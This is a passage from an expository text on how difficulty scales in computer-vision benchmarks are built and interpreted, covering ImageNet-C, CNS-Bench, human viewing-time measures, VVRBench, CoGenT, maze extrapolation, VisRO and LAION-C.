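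That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiment doesn't establish it. All 163 answers were wrong, so restoring the signals brought back mistakes rather than correct judgements of depth. This model also has four parallel mergers. Restoring one leaves corrupted signals in the other three, which could produce the same dip without any loss of information. Maheshwari and colleagues limit the finding to this one model and suggest repeating the attention analysis on a larger one. A more direct test would be to train two small classifiers to predict which of two objects is in front, one using the signals before the merger and the other using those after it. If the merger destroys the information, only the first should succeed.

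## How is a scale of difficulty built and read?

Kassaw and colleagues tested classifiers at three levels of occlusion, the share of an object that is hidden. Occlusion is a difficulty axis, a quantity that the designer can set and that makes items harder as it rises. Each step on the axis is a severity level, and most benchmarks number these from 1 to 5. Testing at several levels gives a curve of accuracy against difficulty, and two models with the same overall score can have very different curves.

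### Choosing what to vary

Designers mostly use four kinds of setting:

- Corruption strength. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, add noise, blur, fog and other corruptions to photographs at five strengths.
- Number of objects. Chen and Guo's scenes of stacked objects contain either 1 to 5 objects or 6 to 10.
- Solution length. Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?*, sort mazes and other puzzles into three levels by the length of the best solution.
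- Strength of a generated effect. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, use an image generator to put an object in gradually heavier snow or fog, or to redraw it more and more like a cartoon.

A good difficulty setting changes one thing at a time. This is hard to do with the number of objects, because a scene with more objects usually has smaller objects and more occlusion too. Chen and Guo therefore varied occlusion separately. Even a simple corruption can introduce a second one. Hendrycks and Dietterich save their images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a noisy photograph in their set also has slight compression damage.

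The right answer also has to stay the same as difficulty increases, which is harder to guarantee at the highest levels. *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for steering an image model's internal representations, uses Hendrycks and Dietterich's images but leaves out the strongest level of corruption because it often obscures the object. The label on such an image is still formally correct, but nobody could identify the object from the picture.

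Finally, the scale should run from items that every model gets right to items that none does, because a model's breaking point is visible only if the scale extends past it. The puzzles of Zhu and colleagues are an example of a scale that is too hard for the model under test. Models have to write out a complete solution, which a program checks. The researchers compared plain reasoning in text with a condition in which the model also received a copy of the picture with a grid and coordinates drawn on it.

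| Mazes solved | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, text reasoning only | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with the grid | 90% | 33% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, text reasoning only | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with the grid | 55% | 0% | 0% |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the medium and hard mazes can't show whether the grid helps, since the score is zero with or without it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that when models draw such aids for themselves, the benefit becomes unreliable as the puzzles get harder. They may well be right, but part of the apparent decline could be a floor effect, since a model needs some chance of solving an item before an aid can raise its score.

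### ImageNet-C and its score

Hendrycks and Dietterich's dataset, ImageNet-C, made severity levels a standard part of testing classifiers. A program applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation photographs. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each comes in five strengths, giving 75 altered versions of every photograph. Where possible, the program adds variation within a level, so no two photographs get the same cloud of fog. Models are not supposed to train on these corruptions, and the researchers provide four others, such as spatter on the lens, for tuning.

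The score divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, the 2012 network. Let E(s, c) be the share of images that the model gets wrong at level s of corruption c. The corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + E(2, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet],

and the average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100% by definition and ResNet-50 scores 76.7%, so ResNet-50 makes about three quarters as many errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide in this way because corruptions differ in difficulty. Fog, for example, often hides an object's category more than a change in brightness does. They add that any baseline would do, even one that errs on every image, in which case the score is simply the average error.

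A second score isolates the damage that corruption does. It subtracts the error on clean photographs first:

relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / [the same sum for AlexNet].

ResNet-50 scores 105% on this measure. It made only 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean photographs (23.9% against 43.5%), but lost slightly more accuracy when the photographs were corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness to corruption had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that most of the apparent progress came from better accuracy on clean images. Robustness can also improve with little gain in clean accuracy. ResNeXt-50 was only one point more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean photographs, but its relative score was 88.6%.

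The relative score needs the ordinary one beside it, because a classifier that always answers "dog" gets a perfect zero.

Both scores are now largely historical, although Dünkel and colleagues still reported the relative one in 2025, with AlexNet as the reference. Because the scores add the five levels together, they can't show where on the scale a model fails. They also measure difficulty in units of one old network's errors, so if AlexNet were unusually bad at some corruption, every later model would look good at it.

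### Turning an image generator into a scale

Most of ImageNet-C's corruptions work like filters on a finished picture, whereas real snow changes the scene itself. A text-to-image generator can draw a snowy scene, but its prompts offer only two settings, "a picture of a husky" and "a picture of a husky in heavy snow", and the second may also produce a different dog in a different pose. CNS-Bench solves both problems by adding a slider to Stable Diffusion 2.0, a diffusion model. Diffusion models generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step, guided by the text.

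Dünkel and colleagues built the benchmark in five steps:

1. They taught the generator what each of 100 ImageNet categories looks like in ImageNet itself, by learning a new "word" for each category from its photographs. This brought the generated pictures closer to the originals. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 74% of them, compared with 68% for pictures from ordinary prompts.
2. For every category and every effect, they trained a small set of extra weights that pushes the generator from "husky" towards "husky in heavy snow". With 14 effects (eight artistic styles and six kinds of bad weather), that made 1,400 sets, each of which took one to two hours on a graphics processor.
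3. They generated each picture at six settings from the same random starting noise. The generator's weights are θ* = θ + s·θₛₗᵢ𝒹ₑᵣ, where θ is the original weights, θₛₗᵢ𝒹ₑᵣ the extra ones and s the slider setting: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5. The slider stays off for the first quarter of the denoising steps, when the layout of the picture forms, so the husky keeps roughly the same shape and place.
4. They removed pictures that no longer showed their category.
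5. They ran more than 40 classifiers on the remaining 192,168 pictures.

The fourth step matters most for the validity of the scores. If the slider is set too high, the generator can hide the husky or turn it into something else, and a classifier that doesn't label the picture "husky" has made no mistake. Earlier benchmarks used CLIP to check whether each picture still matched its caption. Dünkel and colleagues combined four checks, two that compare the picture with a caption and two that compare it with the same picture at setting 0. They discarded any picture that failed two of the four. None of the checks uses a model trained on ImageNet, since such a filter might favour the classifiers under test.

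Graduate students labelled a sample of pictures by hand, which allowed a comparison of the two filters:

| | Pictures that lost their category, removed | Good pictures, wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP and captions only | 90% | 36% |
| Four checks | 88% | 12% |

The second column matters because the good pictures that a filter wrongly removes tend to be the hard ones, so a filter that is too strict makes the benchmark easier. ResNet-50 lost less accuracy on the pictures that passed the CLIP filter than on those that people had approved. In a final check of 300 pictures that had passed the new filter, three (1%) didn't show their category. These errors are probably concentrated at the strong settings, where the rate could be higher.

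The slider is also an imperfect measure of how strong the effect is. Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP to measure how strongly each picture showed the intended effect, and it increased in only 73% of the steps from one setting to the next. People could clearly see the effect in 24% of the pictures at setting 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5. Pictures at the low settings are therefore close to the clean ones, and most models score almost the same on them.

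### Failure points

A continuous scale allows a measurement for each image as well as for each level. The failure point is the smallest slider setting at which the classifier gets the image wrong:

failure point = min {s : f(x(s)) ≠ c},

where x(s) is the picture at setting s and c is its category. If a model recognises a husky at settings 0, 0.5 and 1 but says "malamute" at 1.5, its failure point for that husky is 1.5. Collecting the failure points of all the images in a histogram shows whether a model degrades gradually or breaks down at one place.

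Both patterns appear in CNS-Bench. Failures build up gradually as snow gets heavier, but with the cartoon effect, many occur together around setting 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may start predicting "comic book", which is an ImageNet category. If so, strengthening the cartoon effect adds evidence for a wrong answer, as zebra stripes did in Kassaw and colleagues' occlusion test, and accuracy drops suddenly partly because ImageNet includes that category.

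The formula records only the first error, and a model can be right again at a higher setting. Hendrycks and Dietterich made a companion set of image sequences in which a photograph changes very slightly from frame to frame. When the scale changed, ResNet-18's answer differed between consecutive frames 15.6% of the time. A failure point is a fair summary only if a model that fails at one setting mostly keeps failing at higher ones, so a designer should check for this before reporting failure points. In CNS-Bench, failure points are also only as precise as the half-unit steps between settings.

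Rankings of models changed along the scale. With the painting effect, a standard vision transformer was the most robust of the compared designs at low settings but did worse than the others at high ones. The averages over all 14 effects contain an even clearer case:

| Slider setting | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 90% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% | 85% |
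| CLIP (large vision transformer) | 87% | 87% | 87% | 86% | 85% | 82% | 86% |

ResNet-50 is ahead up to setting 1 and ten points behind at setting 2.5, but the averages differ by only one point. Dünkel and colleagues found similar ranking changes when they tested ImageNet-C's contrast corruption at seven strengths, so the effect isn't limited to generated images.

CNS-Bench covers only part of the range that a scale ideally should, since even ResNet-50 recognises 72% of the pictures at the strongest setting. The pictures also start out easy. ResNet-50 scores 91% at setting 0 but 80% on the real ImageNet validation set, partly because the benchmark uses only 100 categories and filters its pictures. Dünkel and colleagues checked two of the effects on all 1,000 categories and found that using only 100 inflated the starting accuracy but produced similar drops in accuracy, so the drops are more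 trustworthy than the accuracies themselves.

Dünkel and colleagues also compared the generated weather with real weather in photographs from Zhao and colleagues' OOD-CV. A ResNet-50 trained for that benchmark scored about 95% on generated pictures up to setting 1.5. Its score then declined, fastest in fog, but stayed above the 68% it scored on the real photographs of bad weather. Dünkel and colleagues attribute the gap to other differences in the real photographs, such as image quality and size. The generated weather may also be milder.

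### Two models with the same average

Changes of ranking are easiest to follow with made-up numbers. Suppose that two models score as follows on a benchmark with five severity levels:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 90% | 80% | 60% | 25% | 70% |
| Model B | 80% | 76% | 71% | 65% | 58% | 70% |

ImageNet-C's corruption error would also be the same for both models, whatever the baseline, because it depends only on the sum of each model's errors. The relative version, which measures the accuracy lost from clean images, would differ. If A scores 97% on clean images and B 82%, A loses 2, 7, 17, 37 and 72 points at the five levels, 135 in total, while B loses 2, 6, 11, 17 and 24, 60 in total.

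Which model is better depends on the images it will be used on. In an app that sorts holiday photographs, perhaps 80% of the images are at level 1 and 5% at each of the other levels. A would classify 89% of them correctly and B 78%. On a snowplough camera used half the time at level 4 and half at level 5, A would classify 43% correctly and B 62%. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruption as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. Their published score weights every level equally, as if severe fog were as common as light fog.

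The average also depends on the highest level the designer includes. Without level 5, A's average rises to 81% and B's to only 73%. *SwordBench* had good reason to leave out ImageNet-C's top level, but such a choice can determine which of two models has the higher average.

Four features of the curves are worth reading:

**Slope.** A loses 70 points of accuracy between level 1 and level 5, and B loses 22. When the slope is steep, small changes in conditions cause large changes in accuracy, so the user has to know the conditions well. The slope is meaningful only relative to how the designer spaced the levels.

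Model A leads by nine points at level 3 and trails by five at level 4. Straight lines drawn between the scores at these levels cross at about level 3.6, where both models score 67%. This estimate is only as certain as the scores around it. With 100 images per level, the standard error of the difference is about seven points, so a five-point gap could be due to chance. With 2,000 images per level, the standard error is about 1.5 points. Dünkel and colleagues treat two models as tied if the error margins of their accuracies overlap.

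**Ceiling.** Percentage points understate differences near the top of a scale. At level 1, a third model might score 96%, one point above A. That gap might reflect only a few wrong labels, but A's error rate is 5% and the third model's is 4%, so A makes a quarter more errors.

**Floor.** If the questions were multiple choice with four options, A's 25% at level 5 would be the floor, the score expected from guessing. A's ability to recognise anything may have disappeared well before level 5, and a level 6 would add no information about it. The level at which a model first reaches the floor is still informative, and so is how far B scores above it.

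### Why level 3 of one distortion is not level 3 of another

Levels 1 to 5 rank the strength of a single corruption. They aren't comparable across corruptions, because the level sets how far pixels stray from their true values for noise, but how widely each point smears for blur. In *SwordBench*, CLIP's accuracy visibly declined from level 3 under Gaussian noise but only from level 4 under shot noise, although both add random grain. Glass blur and darkening also had different effects at the same level in Saxena and colleagues' tests of vision-language models.

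People show the same mismatch. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed distorted images that Robert Geirhos and colleagues had published in 2021, together with human volunteers' answers. One distortion, low-pass filtering, blurs the image. Another, high-pass filtering, removes the smooth shading and leaves mostly fine edges. Each comes in seven strengths. At the sixth, volunteers still recognised blurred objects more often than chance, but not high-pass ones.

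Dividing by AlexNet's errors was an attempt to fix this. Xu and colleagues object that the resulting scale is still arbitrary because it reflects the peculiarities of one network. They propose measuring how much harder each distortion makes recognition for people.

The collection has 65 distortion conditions, where a condition is one distortion at one strength. Four people saw each condition and sorted the objects into 16 categories. Another 28 accuracy scores come from undistorted images. The first step is to convert each person's accuracy a into a logit,

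l = ln(a / (1 − a)),

which is 0 at 50% and grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. This deals with the ceiling problem, since going from 98% to 99% halves the errors and moves the logit by 0.7, while going from 50% to 51% moves it by 0.04. The difficulty score of a condition is then

Δ = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on clean images) / standard deviation of the clean logits.

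Statisticians call this quantity Glass's Δ. The divisor is the spread of the clean scores alone, so every condition is measured in the same unit. If it included the spread of the distorted scores, a condition on which people disagreed widely would look easier than it is.

The clean logits have a mean of 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%, and a standard deviation of 0.28. If all four people score 80% on some condition, their logit is 1.39 and Δ = (1.39 − 2.14) / 0.28 = −2.7. A few more values show how the scale behaves:

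| Human accuracy | Logit | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 89% (typical clean image) | 2.14 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.39 | −2.7 |
| 50% | 0 | −7.6 |
| 6.25% (guessing among 16) | −2.71 | −17.3 |

Different distortions can share a scale based on how hard they make recognition for people. For example, low-pass filtering at parameter 5, high-pass filtering at parameter 1 and one version of a scrambling distortion at parameter 8 look very different, but they make recognition about equally hard.

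Xu and colleagues then fitted a mixture of bell curves to the scores, and two standard statistical criteria both favoured four of them. They read the four groups as regimes of difficulty:

- The reference regime contains clean images and lightly distorted ones.
- In the near regime, human accuracy falls moderately.
- The far regime is a transition, in which accuracy falls at different rates for different distortions.
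- In the extreme regime, people are at chance.

The extreme regime consists of the 11 conditions on which people did no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues recommend leaving it out when comparing models with people, and analysing the near and far regimes separately, partly because different kinds of model make the most human-like errors in each. The scale thus gives a principled way to identify where a distortion has removed the answer from the image, which *SwordBench* judged by eye.

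The details call for caution because each condition rests on data from only four people, and the boundaries between the regimes depend on which strengths the original experimenters chose. Xu and colleagues suspect that the far regime is so spread out because few conditions fall there. The volunteers saw each image for only a fifth of a second, so the scale describes what people can recognise at a glance.

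### Difficulty defined by people, by a model or by structure

A picture's difficulty can be measured by how long people need to see it to reach a fixed accuracy. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) defines the minimum viewing time as the shortest duration at which half of the viewers identify the object correctly. Each picture appears on a screen for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds or for 10 seconds. A patterned mask follows, and the viewer picks the object from a list of 50. Seven people saw each picture at each duration, and no one saw the same picture twice. The study collected about 200,000 answers for 4,771 pictures from ImageNet and ObjectNet.

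Mayo and colleagues found that ImageNet and ObjectNet consist mostly of pictures that people recognise almost at once, and that close to 90% of a model's score on them comes from such pictures. ObjectNet was no harder for people than ImageNet, despite the variation its makers built in. Most models did much worse on the pictures that needed long viewing, while people in a controlled laboratory remained nearly perfect when they had time to look. In most families of models, with CLIP the main exception, the larger versions improved on the easy pictures but hardly at all on the hard ones.

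This measure works on undistorted natural photographs, where a designer has no distortion strength to adjust. Mayo and colleagues estimate that calibrating a dataset costs only a few hundred dollars. However, the measure ranks images by difficulty without explaining why they are hard. The hard pictures tended to be unusual, dimly lit or partly hidden, but an existing set of labels for such properties in ImageNet did not correlate with viewing time. The researchers also cropped every picture around its object, so their times leave out the difficulty of finding something in a cluttered room. Online viewers with slow monitors probably saw the shortest flashes for about twice as long as intended.

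The alternative is to let a model define difficulty. AlexNet's error rate does this for whole types of corruption. Other measures rate single images by how late in training a network learns to classify the image, how deep in the network the final answer first appears, or how small a change to the pixels can fool it. All three are automatic, and Mayo and colleagues found that each correlates to some extent with human viewing time. Together they sorted images into short, medium and long viewing times with 47.7% accuracy, which is better than chance but far too low to replace human measurements. Measures of this kind also rate ObjectNet as much harder than ImageNet, though it isn't much harder for people. Such a scale changes whenever the model does, so a benchmark tuned to one network may be easy for the next.

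A human scale is more stable, but it doesn't predict what is hard for a machine, as Swin's trouble with fine meshes showed. It therefore makes sense to use people to establish that an item is fair and place it on a scale, and then use the models' curves to find where machines depart from that scale.

Difficulty can also come from an item's structure, such as the number of objects in a scene or moves in a solution. The designer can calculate this number before any person or model has seen the item and can generate new items at any level. Whether the number tracks difficulty has to be checked empirically, and a recent test of image generators includes a good example of how to do this.

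### Extending a saturated scale

In VVRBench, the model receives a description and has to draw the picture, the reverse of the usual task. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark, which uses prompts about coloured circles, squares and triangles, such as "Place the purple circle below the yellow square." A program finds the shapes in the resulting pixels and counts the picture as correct only if it meets every requirement.

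The difficulty of a prompt is the sum of the costs of its requirements. Most of them cost

L(n) = 1 + log₂ n,

where n is the number of objects that the requirement concerns. In the example, the colour, shape and number of the circle cost 1 each, as do those of the square. "Below" concerns two objects and costs 1 + log₂ 2 = 2, so the total is 8. The logarithm makes a requirement about eight objects cost four times as much as one about a single object, not eight times as much.

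Li and colleagues tested the formula by pairing solved tasks with failed ones and measuring how often the failed task had the higher complexity. If complexity were unrelated to difficulty, this would happen 50% of the time. The median across 19 models was 86%. Counting the objects alone gave 82%, so the formula is a modest improvement on a much cruder measure.

The main benchmark has 10,000 prompts with complexities from 3 to 48, in five ranges of about 2,000 prompts each:

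| Correct pictures | 3–16 | 16–21 | 21–26 | 26–31 | 31–48 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 97.7% | 98.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 65.7% | 86.9% |
| FLUX.2-dev | 49.9% | 24.3% | 12.4% | 5.9% | 2.2% | 19.2% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 45.5% | 19.6% | 14.8% | 8.6% | 4.3% | 18.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 12.0% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 2.8% |

GPT-Image-2 is at the ceiling in the first two ranges, and Stable Diffusion is at the floor in the last three. FLUX.2-dev and HunyuanImage-2.1 have almost the same overall score, but FLUX is better at simple prompts, up to the second range, and Hunyuan is better at complicated ones, from the third range on.

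At the top, the scale had stopped working. On a smaller version with 820 prompts, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst solved 84.5% and its GPT-Image-2 solved 82.2%. That is a difference of 19 prompts, which chance could easily produce. Li and colleagues therefore generated 720 harder prompts, with complexities from 45 to 80:

| Correct pictures | 45–56 | 57–68 | 69–80 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
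| GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst | 31.7% | 24.6% | 7.9% | 21.4% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 17.5% | 10.8% | 2.5% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image | 10.0% | 4.2% | 7.9% | 7.4% |
| GPT-Image-1-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The two models that had nearly tied now solve 154 and 74 prompts, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Because a program writes and checks the prompts, the extension needed no new photographs and no human labels.

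However, the harder set also adds 14 new kinds of requirement, so it is not purely a continuation of the old scale. Most of the new requirements are about whole groups, such as that each circle must contain a different square. GPT-Image-2's score fell from 65.7% in the old top range to 17.5% in the lowest new one, even though the two ranges overlap in complexity. Its score had fallen by at most 16 points at each earlier step, so much of this drop probably comes from the new requirements. Averaged over the models, requirements like the one about circles and squares passed in only 34% of checks, while those about colour and shape passed in 95%.

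The extension also has a higher floor, so weaker models score close to zero on it. GPT-Image-1-mini solves 26% of the main benchmark, more than any open model, but only two of the 720 harder prompts. The new range is therefore needed to compare the strongest models but can't replace the original for smaller ones.

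## How can a test tell generalisation from familiarity?

The harder VVRBench prompts were more complex than the originals and also contained new kinds of requirement. A low score could therefore mean that the prompts were harder or that they were unfamiliar to the models.

### Harder items and unfamiliar items

Difficulty depends on properties of the item, such as how much evidence remains in the image or how many steps the answer takes. Familiarity depends on both the item and the model's training data. A moth camouflaged on bark is hard to spot even for a model that has trained on thousands of similar photographs. A clear picture of a dog drawn in short vertical strokes is easy for a person, but it may be unlike anything in a model's training data.

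Making an image harder can also make it less familiar to the model. At the strongest noise level in ImageNet-C, the grain hides more of the object, and the picture also differs more from the clean photographs on which most classifiers trained. The fall in accuracy between level 1 and level 5 doesn't show how much each effect contributed. Designers can separate the effects by changing one while holding the other fixed, or by testing models with different training on the same images.

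### Interpolation, extrapolation and new combinations

The separation is easiest when a few independent factors, such as size, colour and position, fully describe each image. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, used such images to define three tests:

- Interpolation uses new values inside the trained range, such as medium-sized hearts after training on small and large ones.
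- Extrapolation uses values beyond the trained range, such as large hearts after training on small and medium ones.
- Composition uses new combinations of familiar values, such as large hearts and small squares after training on small hearts and large squares.

One study trained more than 2,000 models, using 17 different approaches, to identify the factors in each image. Accuracy was generally lower on tests of interpolation, composition and extrapolation than on a random split of the same images. The drop was largest on photographs of real objects attached to a robotic finger. On simple computer-drawn rooms, the models mostly succeeded at interpolation and composition, but not at extrapolation.

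The extrapolation errors had a consistent direction. For each image, Schott and colleagues computed

r = |prediction − training average| / |true value − training average|.

Suppose the training images show sizes 1 to 3, with an average of 2, and the test object has size 5. A model that answers 3 gets r = 1/3, because its answer is only a third of the way from the average to the true size. Almost all the measured values of r lay between 0 and 1, so the models' predictions for unfamiliar sizes and positions were biased towards the training range. When only one factor was out of range, the models still predicted the others fairly well, which a single score for the whole answer would hide.

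A designer can also use distance from the training data as a separate axis of difficulty. *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation* (Webb, Dulberg and colleagues, 2020) grades visual analogy problems by how far they lie from the region that the training examples span.

The best-known test of new combinations is CoGenT, which Justin Johnson and colleagues released in 2017 as part of CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of cubes, cylinders and spheres with questions about them. CoGenT uses eight colours, but four are enough to show the design:

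| | Grey | Blue | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | trained | trained | held out | held out |
| Cylinder | held out | held out | trained | trained |
| Sphere | trained | trained | trained | trained |

Every shape and every colour appears in training, and only the pairings in the held-out cells are new. A model that has learned that cubes are never red will get a red cube's colour wrong even if it can recognise both red and cubes. The spheres are a control, because they come in every colour in both training and testing.

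On questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders, the best model tested scored 85% on the trained pairings and 51% on the held-out ones. Its accuracy on the colour of spheres hardly changed, so the new pictures were not harder in general. Its accuracy on the material of cubes and cylinders also fell less, from 90% to 81%. A later model, in *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (2018), scored 97.35% on trained pairings and 83.50% on held-out ones.

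*Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) objects to the test because a model that never sees a red cube has no reason to learn that "red" refers to colour and not to shape. The red spheres weaken this objection but don't remove it, since every red object in training is curved. The paper's model learned the new pairings from about 1,000 further images, which suggests that its earlier errors came more from a lack of examples than a lack of ability.

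*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) turns this kind of grid into a general method. Each of two factors has n values, and each value appears in training with only k values of the other factor. With n = 4 and k = 2, the model trains on 8 of the 16 cells and is tested on the other 8. Accuracy on the unseen cells improved with more values and more pairings, but not with more images of the same cells.

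They also prove that two pairings per value can be enough if the network represents each combination as a sum, with one vector for the colour and one for the shape. In that case

v(red cube) = v(red sphere) − v(blue sphere) + v(blue cube),

because the sphere and blue parts cancel. The network can therefore place a red cube correctly without having seen one. Pretrained encoders, including CLIP, did better than chance on unseen pairings but were far from perfect, so they probably have this structure only in part.

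### From small mazes to large ones

Easy-to-hard generalisation is a form of extrapolation in which a model trains on small problems and is tested on larger ones. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 50,000 pictures of mazes 9 squares wide and tested them on mazes 13 squares wide. An answer counted as correct only if it marked exactly the right path.

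Recurrent networks apply the same block of layers repeatedly and can run for extra rounds on a larger maze. At a depth of 44 layers, they solved 29.7% of the larger mazes, while feed-forward networks solved 22.5%. Recurrent networks trained with 20 rounds solved about half. With five more rounds and no further training, they solved more than 70%.

A later recurrent network, DT-Net, generalised to much larger mazes. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) found in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* that, after training on the mazes 9 squares wide, DT-Net solved every test maze up to 99 squares wide when given 3,000 rounds. Counting only the places where a path can run, that is an increase from 25 cells to 2,500.

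They then let the mazes start anywhere, which hardly affects how hard a maze is for a person. All the training mazes had started at a dead end, so there was only one possible first move. With the new starts, accuracy on 9-square mazes fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and from 100% to 94% for a second network with a different design. Accuracy also dropped quickly once the mazes contained loops, and extra rounds did not help.

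DT-Net's mistakes on looped mazes suggest that it had learned something like a simple procedure: block off every dead end until only the route remains. This procedure fails on a maze with loops, because a loop contains no dead end and so stays in the answer. On 143,000 test mazes, DT-Net's output matched the procedure's output 98.8% of the time, including its mistakes. But the procedure works with a start in any position and DT-Net does not, so the network had learned something narrower than the procedure.

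If DT-Net had been tested only on mazes of different sizes, it would have seemed able to solve mazes in general. Training on mazes with a few loops greatly improved accuracy on looped mazes, but the retrained networks did worse on larger mazes.

### VisRO: four trained levels and a separate split

*AdaLoop* (Han, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to vision-language models. Its dataset, VisRO, contains 24 kinds of puzzle, such as counting overlapping icons, reading metro maps and working out what a folded cube looks like. A program draws each scene and computes the answer from it.

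Training covers four levels, called easy, medium, hard and xhard, and the ordinary test consists of new puzzles at the same levels. A separate out-of-distribution split raises the complexity or changes the generation rules or the look of the images:

| Puzzle | Highest trained level | Separate split |
|---|---|---|
| Find matching icons | 20 icons, 6 matching pairs | 25 icons, 8 matching pairs |
| Count stacked blocks | Stacks up to 5 high, at least 30 blocks | Stacks up to 6 high, at least 45 blocks |
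| Recognise a rotated structure | 20 to 28 cubes | 30 to 42 cubes |

In Flow Free, a puzzle about pipes on a grid, the split uses new materials and a way of constructing paths that never occurs in training.

Han and colleagues trained three small models on the generated puzzles. Their AdaLoop method runs part of the vision encoder several times, guided by the question. They also tested commercial models without any training on VisRO:

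| Model | Trained on VisRO | Ordinary test | Separate split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B with AdaLoop | Yes | 69.5% | 25.2% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B with AdaLoop | Yes | 69.9% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 71.3% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | No | 87.6% | 73.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 92.6% | 80.6% |

The commercial models were not trained on the four levels, so for them the separate split should differ mainly in difficulty. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 23 points on it. The two trained models started from almost the same accuracy and lost 44 and 45 points. Their extra loss of over 20 points roughly estimates how much they depended on puzzles like those they trained on.

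The estimate is rough because models with the same average can be good at different puzzles, and the commercial models answered only a tenth of the test items. The split also averages over different kinds of change. GPT-6 Astra scored 95% on ordinary Flow Free puzzles and 100% on those in the separate split, but its score on logic-matrix completion puzzles fell from 96.7% to 20.0%. Separate scores for added complexity and for changed rules would be easier to interpret than one average.

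### LAION-C and the problem of web-scale training

Han and colleagues knew exactly which VisRO images their models had trained on. This is much harder to know for models trained on images collected from the web, which probably include blurred and noisy photographs. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, for pictures resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found them. A good score on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence that a model trained on such data can generalise.

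Li and colleagues therefore built LAION-C from distortions that are very unlikely to occur on the web. They started from ImageNet validation photographs and reduced the task to 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, with 273 photographs in each. They applied six distortions at five levels:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the photograph with another picture of similar average colour.
- Vertical Lines redraws the photograph as short, bent vertical strokes.
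- Glitched shifts parts of the photograph sideways and separates its colour channels.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14 × 14 grid.
- Geometric Shapes covers the photograph with 150 to 1,000 overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.

The strongest level was set so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer could only guess, and the other levels were chosen so that accuracy fell gradually.

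The first evidence that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C is the search, which shows that ImageNet-C's corruptions are common on the web but doesn't measure how rare LAION-C's distortions are.

The second piece of evidence is that LAION-C is harder. Scores on it were lower and more spread out than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories, where they levelled off near the top. This is weak evidence of unfamiliarity, because an image can be hard when little of the object is left, and Li and colleagues had tuned the strongest levels to be nearly impossible.

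The third is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two collections of images by the features that a neural network extracts from them:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average feature vectors of the two collections, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The distance is zero when the averages and the variation match. Li and colleagues used a CLIP encoder and measured a distance of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This distance is the most direct of the three, but it depends on the encoder and has no set value above which an image counts as unfamiliar.

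### Can anyone solve LAION-C?

A low score on LAION-C would mean little if the distortions had destroyed the evidence. To check, Li and colleagues took a large vision transformer and trained it further on more than 336,000 distorted ImageNet training photographs. The table shows its accuracy averaged over the five levels, where guessing gives about 6%:

| Distortion | Before extra training | After extra training |
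|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

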